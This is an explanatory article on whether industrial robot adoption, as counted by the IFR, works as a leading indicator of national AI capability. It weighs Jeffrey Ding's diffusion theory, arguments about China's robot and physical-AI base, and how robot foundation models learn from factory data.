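# Industrial robot and automation adoption as a leading indicator of national AI capability

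## What robot statistics and AI measures count

Industrial robots are programmable arms that weld, paint, lift and assemble in factories. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade body, has published figures on them since 1993. Analysts, governments and the makers of AI indices often cite these figures when judging a country's standing in artificial intelligence. The link seems plausible because a country that has already automated its factories probably has engineers, capital and some experience of reorganising work around machines, all of which AI requires.

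Whether industrial robot adoption can predict a country's AI future depends on what robot statistics count and on what "AI future" means. A country can build AI, use it or grow richer from it, and these do not always go together.

### How the IFR counts robots

*World Robotics 2025*, the IFR's statistical yearbook (Müller, 2025), defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three axes, typically used in industrial automation. An axis is a direction in which the arm can turn or slide. "Reprogrammable" means that an engineer can change the robot's motions without altering its hardware, and "multipurpose" means that the robot can do a different job after a physical alteration, such as a new gripper.

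"Automatically controlled" means that the robot runs a task program, a set of instructions written for a specific job. The definition doesn't require the machine to learn, and most industrial robots follow fixed programs and contain no learned AI. A welding arm that repeats the same forty spots on every car door counts as one robot, as does an arm that uses a neural network to pick loose parts out of a bin.

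The basic figure is annual installations, the number of new robots that a country puts to work in a year. Nearly all the world's robot suppliers report their numbers to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), either directly or through national associations. Some suppliers report shipments instead, which can put a robot in the wrong year, because it may sit for months with the company that builds the production line. It can also put a robot in the wrong country, if a reseller exports it without telling the producer.

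Operational stock is the estimated number of robots in use in a country at the end of a year. It really is an estimate. Japan's robot association reports its own figure, but for every other country the IFR simply adds up the installations of the last twelve years, on the assumption that each robot works for exactly twelve years and then disappears. With $I_t$ for the installations of year $t$ and $S_t$ for the stock:

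$S_t = I_t + I_{t-1} + \dots + I_{t-11}$

The stock therefore changes each year by $I_t - I_{t-12}$, this year's new robots minus those of twelve years ago. A country can buy fewer robots than last year and still see its stock grow if it bought even fewer twelve years earlier. Müller acknowledges that the rule is rough. A pilot study in 2000 suggested a service life closer to 15 years, while some recent cheap robots may last less than five.

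Robot density sets the stock against the size of the manufacturing workforce. It is the operational stock per 10,000 manufacturing employees:

$\text{density} = 10{,}000 \times \text{operational stock} \div \text{manufacturing employees}$

IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* reports that Japan had 446 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024. It also reports that China had around 2 million robots, approximately 4.5 times Japan's stock, which implies that Japan had roughly 450,000. Dividing Japan's stock by its density gives about 10.1 million manufacturing workers (10,000 × 450,000 ÷ 446).

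If Japanese factories shed 5% of their workers and bought only replacement robots, density would rise to about 469 robots per 10,000 employees, even though the number of robots had not changed. Density also changes when worker counts are revised. These counts come from the OECD, the International Labour Organization, Eurostat and national statistics offices, according to Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1,000 employees* (2026), and they arrive late, so the IFR often uses preliminary figures and revises them afterwards. China ranked third in the world in the IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) but 22nd a year later, on updated figures for its workforce. The IFR put South Korea's density at 1,220 for 2024, and the figure for 2025 is 1,066, according to *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) from Evertiq, a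 Swedish electronics trade outlet. Korean factories installed 30,000 new robots in 2025, so the drop more likely reflects a new count of workers than a mass retirement of robots.

### The world's robots in 2025

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years earlier. The total comes from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), which summarises the yearbook *World Robotics 2026*. Annual installations grew by 11% to more than 600,000, and about four fifths of them were in five countries.

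| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change on 2024 | Share of world installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 59% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% | about 6% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | about 6% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | about 5% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | about 4% |

China installed more than nine times as many robots as the United States, and Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of them, or 55%. But because its manufacturing workforce is so large, China has fewer robots per manufacturing worker than the United States. An author can therefore use accurate figures to show China either ahead, by citing installations, or behind, by citing density.

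Installations and density can also give different impressions of a single country's progress. Korean installations have hovered around 31,000 a year since 2019, while density grew by an average of 7% a year over the five years to 2024. The twelve-year rule alone can produce this pattern if each year's 31,000 robots replaced a smaller batch from twelve years before. A shrinking factory workforce would also raise density. Anyone forecasting with "robot adoption" has to specify the series beforehand.

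### What the counts leave out

The IFR's figures leave out a lot of automation. Müller excludes automated storage and retrieval systems, as well as dedicated robots, which are built for and controlled by a single piece of equipment. Dedicated robots include loaders that serve one machine tool, assembly machines for printed circuit boards, and handlers that pick and place finished chips. The arms that move silicon wafers around a chip plant do count because they have their own control system, so the distinction can look arbitrary to outsiders.

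Mobile robots that carry goods across a factory floor usually have no arm, and the IFR classes them as service robots, for which it keeps separate statistics. If a company mounts an arm on such a vehicle, the IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the vehicle as a service robot. Sales of professional service robots rose 24%, according to IFR's *Weltweiter Absatz professioneller Service-Roboter steigt um 24 Prozent* (2026).

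The definition excludes machine tools, such as computer-controlled lathes and milling machines, and software, such as programs that schedule production, track parts or predict when a pump will fail. The exclusion of software is probably the most serious gap for a question about AI, because a plant may spend heavily on the data systems AI needs without adding to its country's robot total. Other plants install many robot arms that run the same program for a decade, which raises the total without much spending on data systems. Automation investment, meaning all the money firms put into machinery and software that replaces or guides manual work, is a much wider category than robots. Nobody measures it across countries nearly as consistently as the IFR counts robots, which is a large part of why people use robot data.

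A last limitation is that the statistics count units, so a small tabletop arm counts the same as a large one that moves car bodies. However, the IFR also estimates the market's monetary value for five large countries.

### Three meanings of national AI capability

"AI capability" covers at least three different things, and a claim that robots forecast it means little until one picks.

Frontier capability is a country's ability to develop AI models at or near the best in the world. A typical measure is the lag, in months, between the world's best model reaching a given score on a set of tests and the country's best model reaching it. A country whose companies hold the top scores has a lag of zero, while most countries have no entry.

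AI diffusion is how widely and deeply a country's people and firms use AI. The measure with the broadest coverage is the AI user share, Microsoft's estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or code) in a given period. Misra, Wang and colleagues introduced it for 147 economies in *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025). They scale up anonymised usage data on Microsoft's products to the whole population. The adjustments account for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, its internet access and its population, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

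The user share counts someone who tried a chatbot once in the period the same as someone who works with one all day, so it measures how many people use generative AI but gives little indication of how much they use it. It is also hard to link to factory automation because it covers only people who use generative AI products, so a steelworks that inspects its sheets with machine vision adds nothing to it. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, and China dominates the robot statistics. Some countries survey firms about whether they use AI, which fills some of these gaps.

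Economic impact is the change in output, productivity or employment that AI brings about in a country. The usual measure is growth in labour productivity, or output per hour worked. Statisticians can observe productivity, but they have to estimate what it would have been without AI. In an example from Microsoft's report, employment of software developers in the United States rose by 8.5% in 2025, to about 2.2 million, while code uploads to GitHub grew quickly worldwide. Microsoft considers this consistent with a theory in which AI makes software cheaper, so customers want more of it and companies hire more developers. That may be right, but many other things could raise employment in one profession in one year, and Microsoft says it is too early to know the full effect.

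A country can score high on one of these measures and low on another. The United States leads in frontier models and the infrastructure behind them, but Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* ranked it 24th in the world by AI user share at the end of 2025, with 28.3%. The United Arab Emirates ranked first, with 64.0%.

This is because frontier capability and diffusion depend on different things. A handful of companies with very large budgets, specialised chips and a few thousand experts can give a country frontier capability, whatever the rest of its population does. Diffusion depends on the wider population's internet access and digital skills, on prices, and on how well the product works in the local language. Countries can also adopt models built abroad. Use of ChatGPT surged in South Korea after OpenAI, an American company, released GPT-5, which handled Korean much better than its predecessors.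 An American advance in frontier capability thus increased diffusion in South Korea without requiring any work from Korean laboratories.

AI can also spread widely before it has much economic impact, because it is plausibly a general-purpose technology. Such technologies, like electricity, spread through most of the economy but need many complementary changes before they bring economic gains. Workers can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but their employer may need years to redesign jobs, retrain staff and clean up its data. Until then, the share of AI users may be high while productivity stays flat.

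### When an indicator leads

A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the thing being forecast and improves the forecast over a simple baseline. For example, builders need permits before they can lay foundations, so a jump in building permits this spring signals more construction later in the year. A leading indicator doesn't have to cause what it predicts. If good engineering schools lead to both robot adoption and, some years later, AI use, then robot adoption could help predict AI use even if no robot ever helped anybody adopt AI.

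A candidate has to pass three tests.

Robot adoption is a leading indicator of AI capability only if countries that raised their robot adoption went on to raise their AI capability. A rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two orderings of the same countries agree, can show that countries with many robots also have much AI today, but it describes a single moment. Operational stock is poorly suited to measuring changes in adoption because the stock of 2025 still includes robots from 2014. Annual installations respond faster, but they also fluctuate with the investment plans of a few carmakers.

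Robot data is also published later than some AI data. The IFR released its installation figures for 2025 in late September 2026 and its robot densities for that year in November. Microsoft had published AI user shares for the first quarter of 2026 in May, half a year before the densities came out. Robot adoption would therefore have to lead AI by at least a couple of years for the data to be useful in forecasting.

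**It improves on the baseline for countries or years not used to fit it.** The baseline is the forecast one would make without the indicator, for example from income per person and the country's present level of AI use. In its simplest form, with $A$ for AI use, $Y$ for income per person and $R$ for robot density, the comparison is between

$A_{\text{next year}} = a + bA_{\text{now}} + cY_{\text{now}}$

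and the same equation with a term $dR_{\text{now}}$ added. One estimates the coefficients on some of the countries, predicts the others, and compares the errors. Say the baseline misses by 3 percentage points on average (an invented number). If robot density cuts the miss to 2 points, it carries real information. If the miss stays at 3, density has only repeated what income already told the forecaster, however impressive the correlation looked on a chart.

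This is a demanding test for robot density because the baseline is already good. Misra and colleagues found a strong correlation between AI user share and GDP. If rich countries also tend to have automated factories, robot density and AI use will be correlated across countries even if nothing else connects them. The user share covers 147 economies, but the IFR publishes robot densities for only about 40. In a sample that small, an extra variable can easily seem to help when it has only fitted the quirks of a few countries, so the test has to use countries that were left out of the fitting.

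**The relation is stable.** The coefficient $d$ should keep its sign and roughly its size when one refits the equation on Europe instead of Asia, on another period, or on revised data. A result fails this test if it depends on whether China ranks third or 22nd. Policy can also make the relation unstable. In Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), IFR president Jane Heffner attributes China's success in modernising its industry to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. If robots used to be a sign of skilled engineers and well-run firms, the same number of robots may be a weaker sign once a government pushes robots into factories as a goal in itself. An equation fitted on the earlier years will then overestimate AI capability. A link that was weak when robots ran fixed programs might also strengthen now that AI is starting to enter the robots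 themselves.

There are four competing views on how well robot data do on tests like these. The first is that robot adoption shows how well a country can put AI to use, because firms that have learned to install and run robots already have much of the know-how they will need for AI. The second is that factory robots build the base for physical AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through robots or other machines, so countries with the factories, suppliers and data will lead as AI moves into the physical world. People who care most about frontier AI tend to hold a third view, that a country's models, computing power and investment are the better gauge and factories are irrelevant. The fourth view is that the robot density figure itself is unreliable because it mostly reflects a country's mix of industries, its wages, the ageing of its workforce and how its statisticians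 count workers.

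## The view that robot adoption shows how well a country can put AI to use

The idea that robot adoption shows how well a country will use AI depends on a broader claim, that a country gains more from spreading a technology through its economy than from inventing it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the fullest case for that claim. Robots are a small part of his work, though he includes them in his evidence on China. His theory is probably the best reason to think that robot numbers are relevant to AI at all.

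### Why adoption might matter more than invention

In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding treats AI as a general-purpose technology, which he says has three features. It keeps improving, usually because an active research field supports it, it has uses in a great many industries, and its benefits depend on further inventions within those industries. Electricity, for instance, raised productivity only after engineers had improved power generation, manufacturers had reorganised their factories and households could buy refrigerators and washing machines.

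If that describes AI, most of its value comes from thousands of later adaptations in steelworks, hospitals and accounting firms, and the country that makes them fastest benefits most, even if the original idea came from elsewhere. Ding therefore distinguishes innovation capacity, a country's ability to produce breakthroughs that are new to the world, from diffusion capacity, its ability to spread breakthroughs across its economy.

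In his testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) concedes that the capacities to invent and to adopt technology often go together. A country that pioneers a method has a head start in using it, and foreigners struggle to copy know-how that engineers never wrote down. The distinction changes a forecast only when a country is stronger in one capacity than the other. Ding says that a country with strong innovation and weak diffusion has a "diffusion deficit". Analysts who judge such a country by its patents and research spending will overrate its long-run growth, and they will underrate the growth of a country with a diffusion surplus, which adopts better than it invents.

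He cites two statistical findings in support. One estimate attributes 93% of total factor productivity growth (output growth that extra labour and capital can't explain) in OECD members to knowledge from abroad. A high share is unsurprising, since any single country produces only a small part of the world's knowledge, but it does mean that even rich countries rely largely on other people's inventions. In the other finding, the economist Michelle Alexopoulos showed that measures of how widely information about new products and processes spreads tracked later changes in productivity better than research spending and patenting did. Her comparison is close to the test a leading indicator has to pass, because she judged each measure by what happened afterwards.

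### The historical cases

Most of Ding's evidence is historical. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) covers three industrial revolutions, and *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable of reviews (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), summarises the cases. In the first revolution, British trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, so machinery and the factory system spread quickly.

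The United States pulled ahead of both Britain and Germany in the second industrial revolution, between 1870 and 1914, even though Germany had star scientists and a dominant chemical industry and looked like the coming power. Ding credits firms in almost every branch of American industry for adopting machine tools and making goods from interchangeable parts. American companies also scaled up basic chemical processes across many industries. Ding uses the United States in this period as his example of a diffusion surplus.

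Ding's example of a deficit is the Soviet Union. Analysts who judged it by its inventions in the decades after the Second World War greatly overestimated its strength. In South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), an interview, Ding says that the Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity but that the United States had spread electricity the most by 1970. Even in the United States, electrification raised productivity only four decades after the first dynamo, because complementary inventions such as the steam turbine had to come first.

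Japan challenged the United States in the third industrial revolution. Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, which then had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

Japan is a problem for anyone who wants to apply Ding's theory to robots. Japanese factories ran far more industrial robots than any other country's in those decades, but Japan fell behind in using the next general-purpose technology. One case can't settle the matter, and David Kang, another of the reviewers, argues that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States anyway. Even so, a forecaster in 1990 who used robot adoption to predict which country would make the best use of computers would have wrongly chosen Japan.

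According to Ding, the breadth of their engineering skills separates the winners from other countries. He told Kuo (2025), in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, that technological leadership depends less on having the most brilliant Silicon Valley than on good channels between Silicon Valley and places like Iowa City. The institutions that matter are therefore universities below the top tier, community colleges, technical associations, and bodies such as Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, which carry applied research to companies. For AI, Ding would ask how many people can do good-enough work, such as fine-tuning an open-source model on an industry's data and building a prototype that fits one company's workflow.

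The reviewers mostly accept the history but doubt its use for forecasting. Drezner objects that nobody can apply the theory until they know which technologies are general-purpose, and Ding provides no way to tell in advance. Ding does cite a study of job advertisements in which machine learning looked more likely to be general-purpose than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain. Similarly, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify beforehand which institutions produce diffusion, so that he isn't inferring good institutions from good outcomes. Ding partly answers this in the book by comparing countries' training of software engineers with their use of computers across a larger sample. That comparison supports skills as a predictor of adoption, but it doesn't show whether robots are a decent proxy for skills.

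### From diffusion to robots

Robots are a small part of Ding's case. He argues that Chinese businesses have been slow to digitise, and he lists industrial robots among the technologies they were slow to adopt, along with digital factories, smart sensors and industrial software. He reasons that a country's record with earlier technologies indicates how it will do with the next one. He doesn't claim that robots prepare a factory for AI, and he gives more weight to cloud computing, which he considers essential for AI applications.

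Some people link robot adoption to AI capability, and the link is quite plausible for a single plant. A company that wants a neural network to spot cracks in metal castings needs a camera and a network connection on the line, along with records of past castings with the faulty ones marked. It also needs people to connect the model's output to a machine that removes bad castings, and to notice when the model makes errors. A plant that already runs robots probably has electronic controllers that can take a signal, technicians who understand them, and a relationship with a system integrator, a firm that designs and installs robot cells. It may also have years of machine records. A plant where people lift and inspect the castings by hand has to install the wiring first.

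The argument is weaker for a country than for a single plant. A robot arm that repeats one fixed program for ten years may produce no useful data. Much AI use also happens in offices, such as law firms that adopt chatbots, where factory equipment doesn't matter. Manufacturing employs a minority of workers in every rich country, so factory know-how could at best predict part of national AI use.

*Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China, argues that the country's large industrial robotics sector and its lead in electric cars give it an edge in "embodied" AI, such as humanoid robots. It adds that the sector depends on AI chips and software from the American company Nvidia. The report's argument is narrower because it is about robots leading to better robots, and it doesn't extend to AI use in banks or hospitals.

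| Step in the argument | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| AI pays off mainly by spreading through the whole economy | Ding; Meg Rithmire and Hao Chen argue something similar for China |
| A country that was slow to adopt earlier digital technologies will probably be slow with AI | Ding |
| Industrial robots belong among those earlier technologies | Ding, who lists them with software, sensors and digital factories |
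| Running robots gives a factory the people, connections and data that industrial AI needs | Others, as an explanation of why robots should matter |
| A large robot sector helps a country build and use AI-driven robots | MERICS, for China |
| A country's robot total forecasts its use of AI in general | Readers who treat robot counts as AI scores; Ding does not say this |

### Rithmire and Chen: AI as an input to production

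Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School and Hao Chen of the Harvard Kennedy School make the most developed recent argument that China is ahead in putting AI to use. Their April 2026 working paper, summarised in the HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, describes Chinese policy as "diffusion-forward". In their account, Chinese officials treat AI as an input to production, for use in factories, logistics and robots, where China already has scale. They say American companies mostly treat AI as a tool for office work, and many aim at artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most intellectual tasks.

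Rithmire and Chen call this mechanism the "investor-state". The Chinese government regulates companies and also buys shares in them, through more than 2,000 state-backed funds that have steered trillions of yuan into sectors such as semiconductors and robots. Beijing then sets a target, and provinces and cities turn it into local mandates. The AI+ initiative of 2024 called for integrating AI with the "real economy". By December 2025, eight ministries had issued targets for manufacturing. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen says these targets extend to individual production processes in industries such as shipbuilding, steel and textiles.

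Proponents' main example is UBTECH, a robot maker from Shenzhen. The city government of Liuzhou, a centre of car manufacturing, invested 200 million yuan in the company to bring it into the local supply chain. UBTECH's plant there reportedly produced its first Walker S2 humanoid robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December. By comparison, Chinese factories installed 354,000 ordinary industrial robots that year. UBTECH has spent an average of 62.4% of its revenue on research, which only a firm whose investors are willing to wait for returns can do.

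Chen argues that a lead in language models doesn't carry over to the physical world by itself, because deployment also takes manufacturers who are willing to try the machines, dense networks of suppliers and a home market that buys. He gives the example of Tesla, which he credits with perhaps the most advanced self-driving system in the world, but which still needed years of work on factories and suppliers before it could mass-produce competitive cars. If he is right, a big robot base indicates strengths that a list of the best models would miss. He still calls models arguably the most important influence on the whole process, and he expects progress in models and progress in deployment to reinforce each other.

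Registrations, funds and patents are limited evidence that this strategy works, because they mostly measure effort. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered more than 1,177 generative AI services by early 2026, nearly a quarter of them from organisations with ties to the state. Such figures show that Beijing is pushing hard, but very little about whether a mid-sized foundry benefits. Rithmire and Chen also report that AI deployment remains concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai, and Chen adds that a handful of developed cities hold the great majority of AI firms and capital. Ding would read that concentration as a symptom of a diffusion deficit, since his test is whether the technology reaches a small business in Qinghai, a poor inland province.

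### Robots in the Stanford AI Index

The AI Index, an annual statistical report from Stanford University, has done much to make robot counts a familiar part of AI comparisons. Its section on robot deployments uses the IFR's data, and its 2026 edition lists robot installations, AI patents and publications among the fields in which China leads. *China closes the AI model gap*, a summary of that edition by CIW, a news site that covers China, puts China's share of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 at 54%. China's share of AI patents was 74.2%.

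The figures themselves are fine, but they are put in the wrong category. In Ding's terms, patents and publications indicate innovation capacity, while robots, if they indicate anything about AI, indicate diffusion capacity, and his argument depends on that distinction. Most of the robots in the 54% are also ordinary arms running fixed programs, which readers could easily forget when they see the number in a report about AI.

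### Opposite readings of China

Ding used robots as evidence that China lags in putting technology to use, while people who now cite robots as evidence that it leads are relying on a different measure.

| Source | What it measures | Date of the data | Result for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Average world rank on the diffusion indicators in the Global Innovation Index | 2020 | 47.2, against 13.8 on the innovation indicators |
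| Ding | Rank on an index of access to and use of digital technology | 2017 | 83rd, 67 places behind the United States |
| Ding | Share of firms using cloud computing | 2018 | Less than half the American share, which was over 85% |
| Ding | Small and medium-sized firms that had begun using data-based predictions in their operations | 2020 | Under a tenth |
| CIW, from the AI Index | Share of the world's new industrial robots | 2024 | 54% |
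| HBS AI Institute, from Rithmire and Chen | Registered generative AI services | Early 2026 | More than 1,177 |

Nearly all of Ding's measures are rates or rankings, such as the share of firms that use a technology. The robot figure is China's share of the world total, and a country with such a large manufacturing sector will have a large share of almost any kind of factory equipment. Ding's measures and the robot figure can therefore both be accurate, just as China leads the world in robot installations but trails the United States in robot density.

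Ding needs the share of firms with at least one robot, which the IFR doesn't publish. Even the number of robots per worker doesn't quite fit his theory, because it doesn't show how widely robots have spread. Suppose two countries each have a million factory workers and 100,000 robots. In one, a hundred car plants own a thousand robots each. In the other, 20,000 firms in dozens of industries own five each. Their robot densities are the same, but a general-purpose technology benefits an economy by spreading across sectors. Ding should therefore expect the second country to do much better with AI, since it has 200 times as many firms that know how to bring in new machinery.

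In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023), Ding told a congressional commission that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt industrial robots, but he based this on reports from 2019 and 2020. He repeated the claim in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), published the same year that China installed 54% of the world's new robots. He also relied on his own judgement to divide the Global Innovation Index's indicators between innovation and diffusion. The United States also ranks worse on diffusion (26.9 on average) than on innovation (11.9), so the case against China is that its gap is about twice as wide.

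In 2023 Ding and two co-authors wrote that China trailed its competitors in language models by years rather than months. By March 2026 the best Chinese model was 2.7% behind the best American one on Arena, a ranking based on people's preferences between answers, according to CIW. That forecast has held up poorly, but it was about invention, where Ding had already rated China highly. On adoption, the Chinese government aims for 70% of key sectors to use AI by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Lawfare's *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026). Terrell (2026), in *America builds AI, China uses it to transform systems*, takes the opposite view to Ding, warning that the United States leads in developing AI but may fall behind in deploying it.

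Lawfare also describes a 2025 ruling in which a Chinese court refused to accept replacement by AI as grounds for dismissing a worker, and required firms to try retraining or reassignment first. Employers who can't easily cut staff have less reason to automate, which makes adoption targets harder to meet.

Ding hasn't changed his mind. His proposal for an American strategy, RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), describes the competition as a marathon of diffusion rather than a sprint to artificial general intelligence. In a June 2026 interview with the Swiss bank UBS, he still expected the United States to lead because China trails in cloud computing and basic digitisation of business records. He adds that American restrictions on foreign students and cuts to higher education could erode this advantage.

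He also told UBS which signals he would watch, and robots weren't among them. He would look first at hiring, because he thinks a sector's job advertisements for machine learning engineers can be a leading indicator that its firms are building AI into their work. He would also track how many tokens (the small units of text that models process) organisations use. He would discount surveys in which 90% of businesses say they use AI, and the same doubt would apply to China's 2030 target if officials measure progress by asking firms.

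His claim in that interview that Chinese companies are less willing to pay for language model subscriptions, which he takes as a sign of weak demand, is open to doubt as a measure of adoption. A firm that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines pays for no subscription, and running a model this way is very close to the skill he regards as the baseline for a country's AI workforce. Subscription spending would therefore understate adoption in the firms he most wants to find.

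If robots are a good sign of diffusion capacity, China's robot boom should have made Ding at least somewhat more optimistic about the country. It hasn't, and the obstacles he lists for China suggest that he is right and that robots are a poor sign. Censorship rules make it risky to release a model that will write about anything, and data rules and security worries keep some firms off the cloud. A Chinese factory can install hundreds of robots without meeting any of the problems that Ding thinks will slow its use of AI.

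### The limits Ding puts on the theory

Ding limits his claims to long-run economic competition, meaning a country's ability to exploit new technology and grow faster than its rivals over decades. He told the Senate committee that the theory has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. He accepts that putting innovation first may be right for military power, control over global supply chains and national prestige.

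The boundary isn't sharp, because armed forces also have to adopt technology, and the first to field an advanced system may be slow to spread it through its units. In a paper with Allan Dafoe, which Ding summarises on his website, he argues from the history of electricity that general-purpose technologies change warfare broadly, after a delay, and partly through gains in civilian productivity. Armed forces that can draw on a strong industrial base in the technology benefit most. He means a base in the general-purpose technology itself, so a country would need many AI engineers and firms that use AI, and many robot arms wouldn't be enough.

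If AI follows the same path as electricity, the productivity gains that would show whether Ding is right about China may not arrive for decades. Until then, forecasters can't check a robot count from 2025 against those gains. Over two or three years, they can at most test whether countries with more robots go on to use more AI.

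## The view that factory robots build the base for AI that acts in the physical world

In the diffusion argument, a robot is at most a sign that its owner copes well with new machinery. The MERICS report and Chen's remarks about suppliers and willing manufacturers point to a stronger claim, that robots are an input to future AI. On this view, suppliers make new robots cheap, factories test and buy them, and robots already in use produce training data, so a country that leads in robots should come to lead in physical AI.

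### Parts suppliers

A factory arm has six or seven motors and a humanoid has 20 to 30 or more, according to *Physical AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) (VerWey, 2026). The joints also need reducers, gears that lower a motor's speed and raise its turning force. Cameras and force sensors detect what the robot is touching. A country whose firms already make these parts in bulk can build new kinds of robots cheaply and change designs quickly.

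China is the usual example. More than 90% of the key parts in humanoid robots now come from domestic suppliers, according to China Money Network's *China's Dominance in Humanoid Robot Shipments Propels Global Scale-Up* (2026). Unitree, a Chinese maker, sells its R1 humanoid from $4,900, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). VerWey puts the usual range at $50,000 to $500,000. Cheap hardware is probably the best-supported part of the case.

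It's less clear that industrial robots built this base. VerWey notes that robot makers rarely order enough parts to sustain a supplier, so nearly all suppliers also serve other industries, such as cars and aerospace. *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, similarly describes established Chinese industries supplying essential components for new ones. If other industries sustain the suppliers, a country's output of electric cars and batteries may predict its success with new robots better than the number of robots in its factories does.

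Japan is also a difficult case for this view. Its factories have used large numbers of robots for decades, Honda pioneered humanoid robots with ASIMO, and one Japanese firm, Harmonic Drive Systems, holds 80% of the market for the precision gears it makes. Yet Chinese companies now ship nearly all the world's humanoids.

Chinese suppliers lost some ground to foreign makers in China's market for ordinary industrial robots in 2025. Their share fell to 55%, from 57% in 2024, according to the IFR. They sold 15% more robots than the year before, but foreign makers' sales in China grew by roughly a quarter.

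### Factories as test sites and first customers

New robots need a place to work while they are still unreliable. A factory suits this better than a home because engineers can keep the lighting constant, put every part in the same position and have someone nearby to step in. *ROSA* (2026), a paper on software for running robot models, describes a near-term "robot factory" in which general-purpose robots do known jobs while people handle the exceptions.

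The American company Figure kept a humanoid robot on the line at a BMW plant in South Carolina for eleven months. According to Stanford HAI, it ran for over 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, or about one every 50 seconds.

In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested two robot arms on a live electric-motor production line at the robot maker Neuromeka in South Korea. Workers there had been inserting three flexible cables into each motor and soldering them by hand. The team used conventional programming for the predictable movements and neural networks only where parts varied. The arms finished 108 motors in just over five hours, and 322 of 324 insert-and-solder operations succeeded. Each motor took 159 seconds, compared with 141 for an experienced worker.

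A company without access to such a line couldn't have run this test, which supports the argument for factories. But the networks needed less than 20 minutes of recorded data per task, so the factory contributed a realistic problem and a quality check rather than a large amount of data.

A country needs some plants willing to host this kind of testing, and its total robot count is a poor measure of how many it has. Amazon reports a million robots in its warehouses, many of them mobile carriers of a kind the IFR excludes from its industrial robot count. American robot density may therefore barely reflect one of the world's largest testing grounds for AI-driven robots.

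China's government is trying to supply the willing factories itself. In 2013 the country lagged behind South Korea, Japan and Germany in robot density, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Embodied Intelligence*, and two years later the Made in China 2025 strategy put robots among its ten priority sectors. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, lists humanoid robots and embodied intelligence as "future industries", according to Wübbeke's *Industrial robot installations* (2026). The draft plan also called for "high-value scenarios" in which models would improve through practical use. A separate policy on AI in manufacturing, translated by CSET, sets targets of 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 typical applications. In June 2026 several ministries started a programme to train humanoids in real workplaces.

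Targets like these can lead factories to install many robots they have little need for. *Implications of the AI+ Manufacturing Initiative*, by USCBC, a trade group of American companies that do business in China, warns of tight budgets, firms that don't share their data, and "performative adoption".

### How a robot model learns

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that developers train broadly and then adapt to particular jobs. The leading type is the vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces a short run of movements, typically the next 10 to 50 actions, according to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026). In symbols, the network is a policy

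$\pi_\theta(A_t \mid o_t, g)$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at time $t$ (camera images and the positions of its joints), $g$ is the instruction, $A_t$ is the next run of actions, and $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts. The robot carries out the actions, looks again and repeats. Training usually goes roughly like this:

1. Developers start with a network that has already learned from images and text what a screwdriver or a cardboard box looks like.
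2. They add records of movement. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot while a computer saves the camera images and the joint movements. This yields exactly the pairs of $o_t$ and $A_t$ that the network needs, but an hour of data costs at least an hour of somebody's work.
3. They stretch the supply with simulation and video. Simulated robots can practise around the clock, although simulators handle soft objects and friction imperfectly. Video of people at work is plentiful, but it doesn't record motor commands, so the network has to infer them.
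4. They fine-tune the network on demonstrations of the particular job, and people often take over when the robot starts to go wrong, which gives it corrections to copy.
5. Once robots are at work, developers can feed their attempts back into training.

Stanford HAI calls data the biggest constraint on such models, because the internet holds billions of pages of text but no comparable collection of robot movements. If robots generated such a collection as they worked, the country with the most robots would have data that others couldn't download.

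Luong (2026) makes this argument most fully in *Two Loops*, a paper for the same congressional commission. In her "physical loop", Chinese firms deploy AI in factories, the deployments generate data, the data improve the models, and better models make further deployment worthwhile. She adds that small specialised models are enough for much of this work, and that American limits on advanced chips therefore barely slow the loop.

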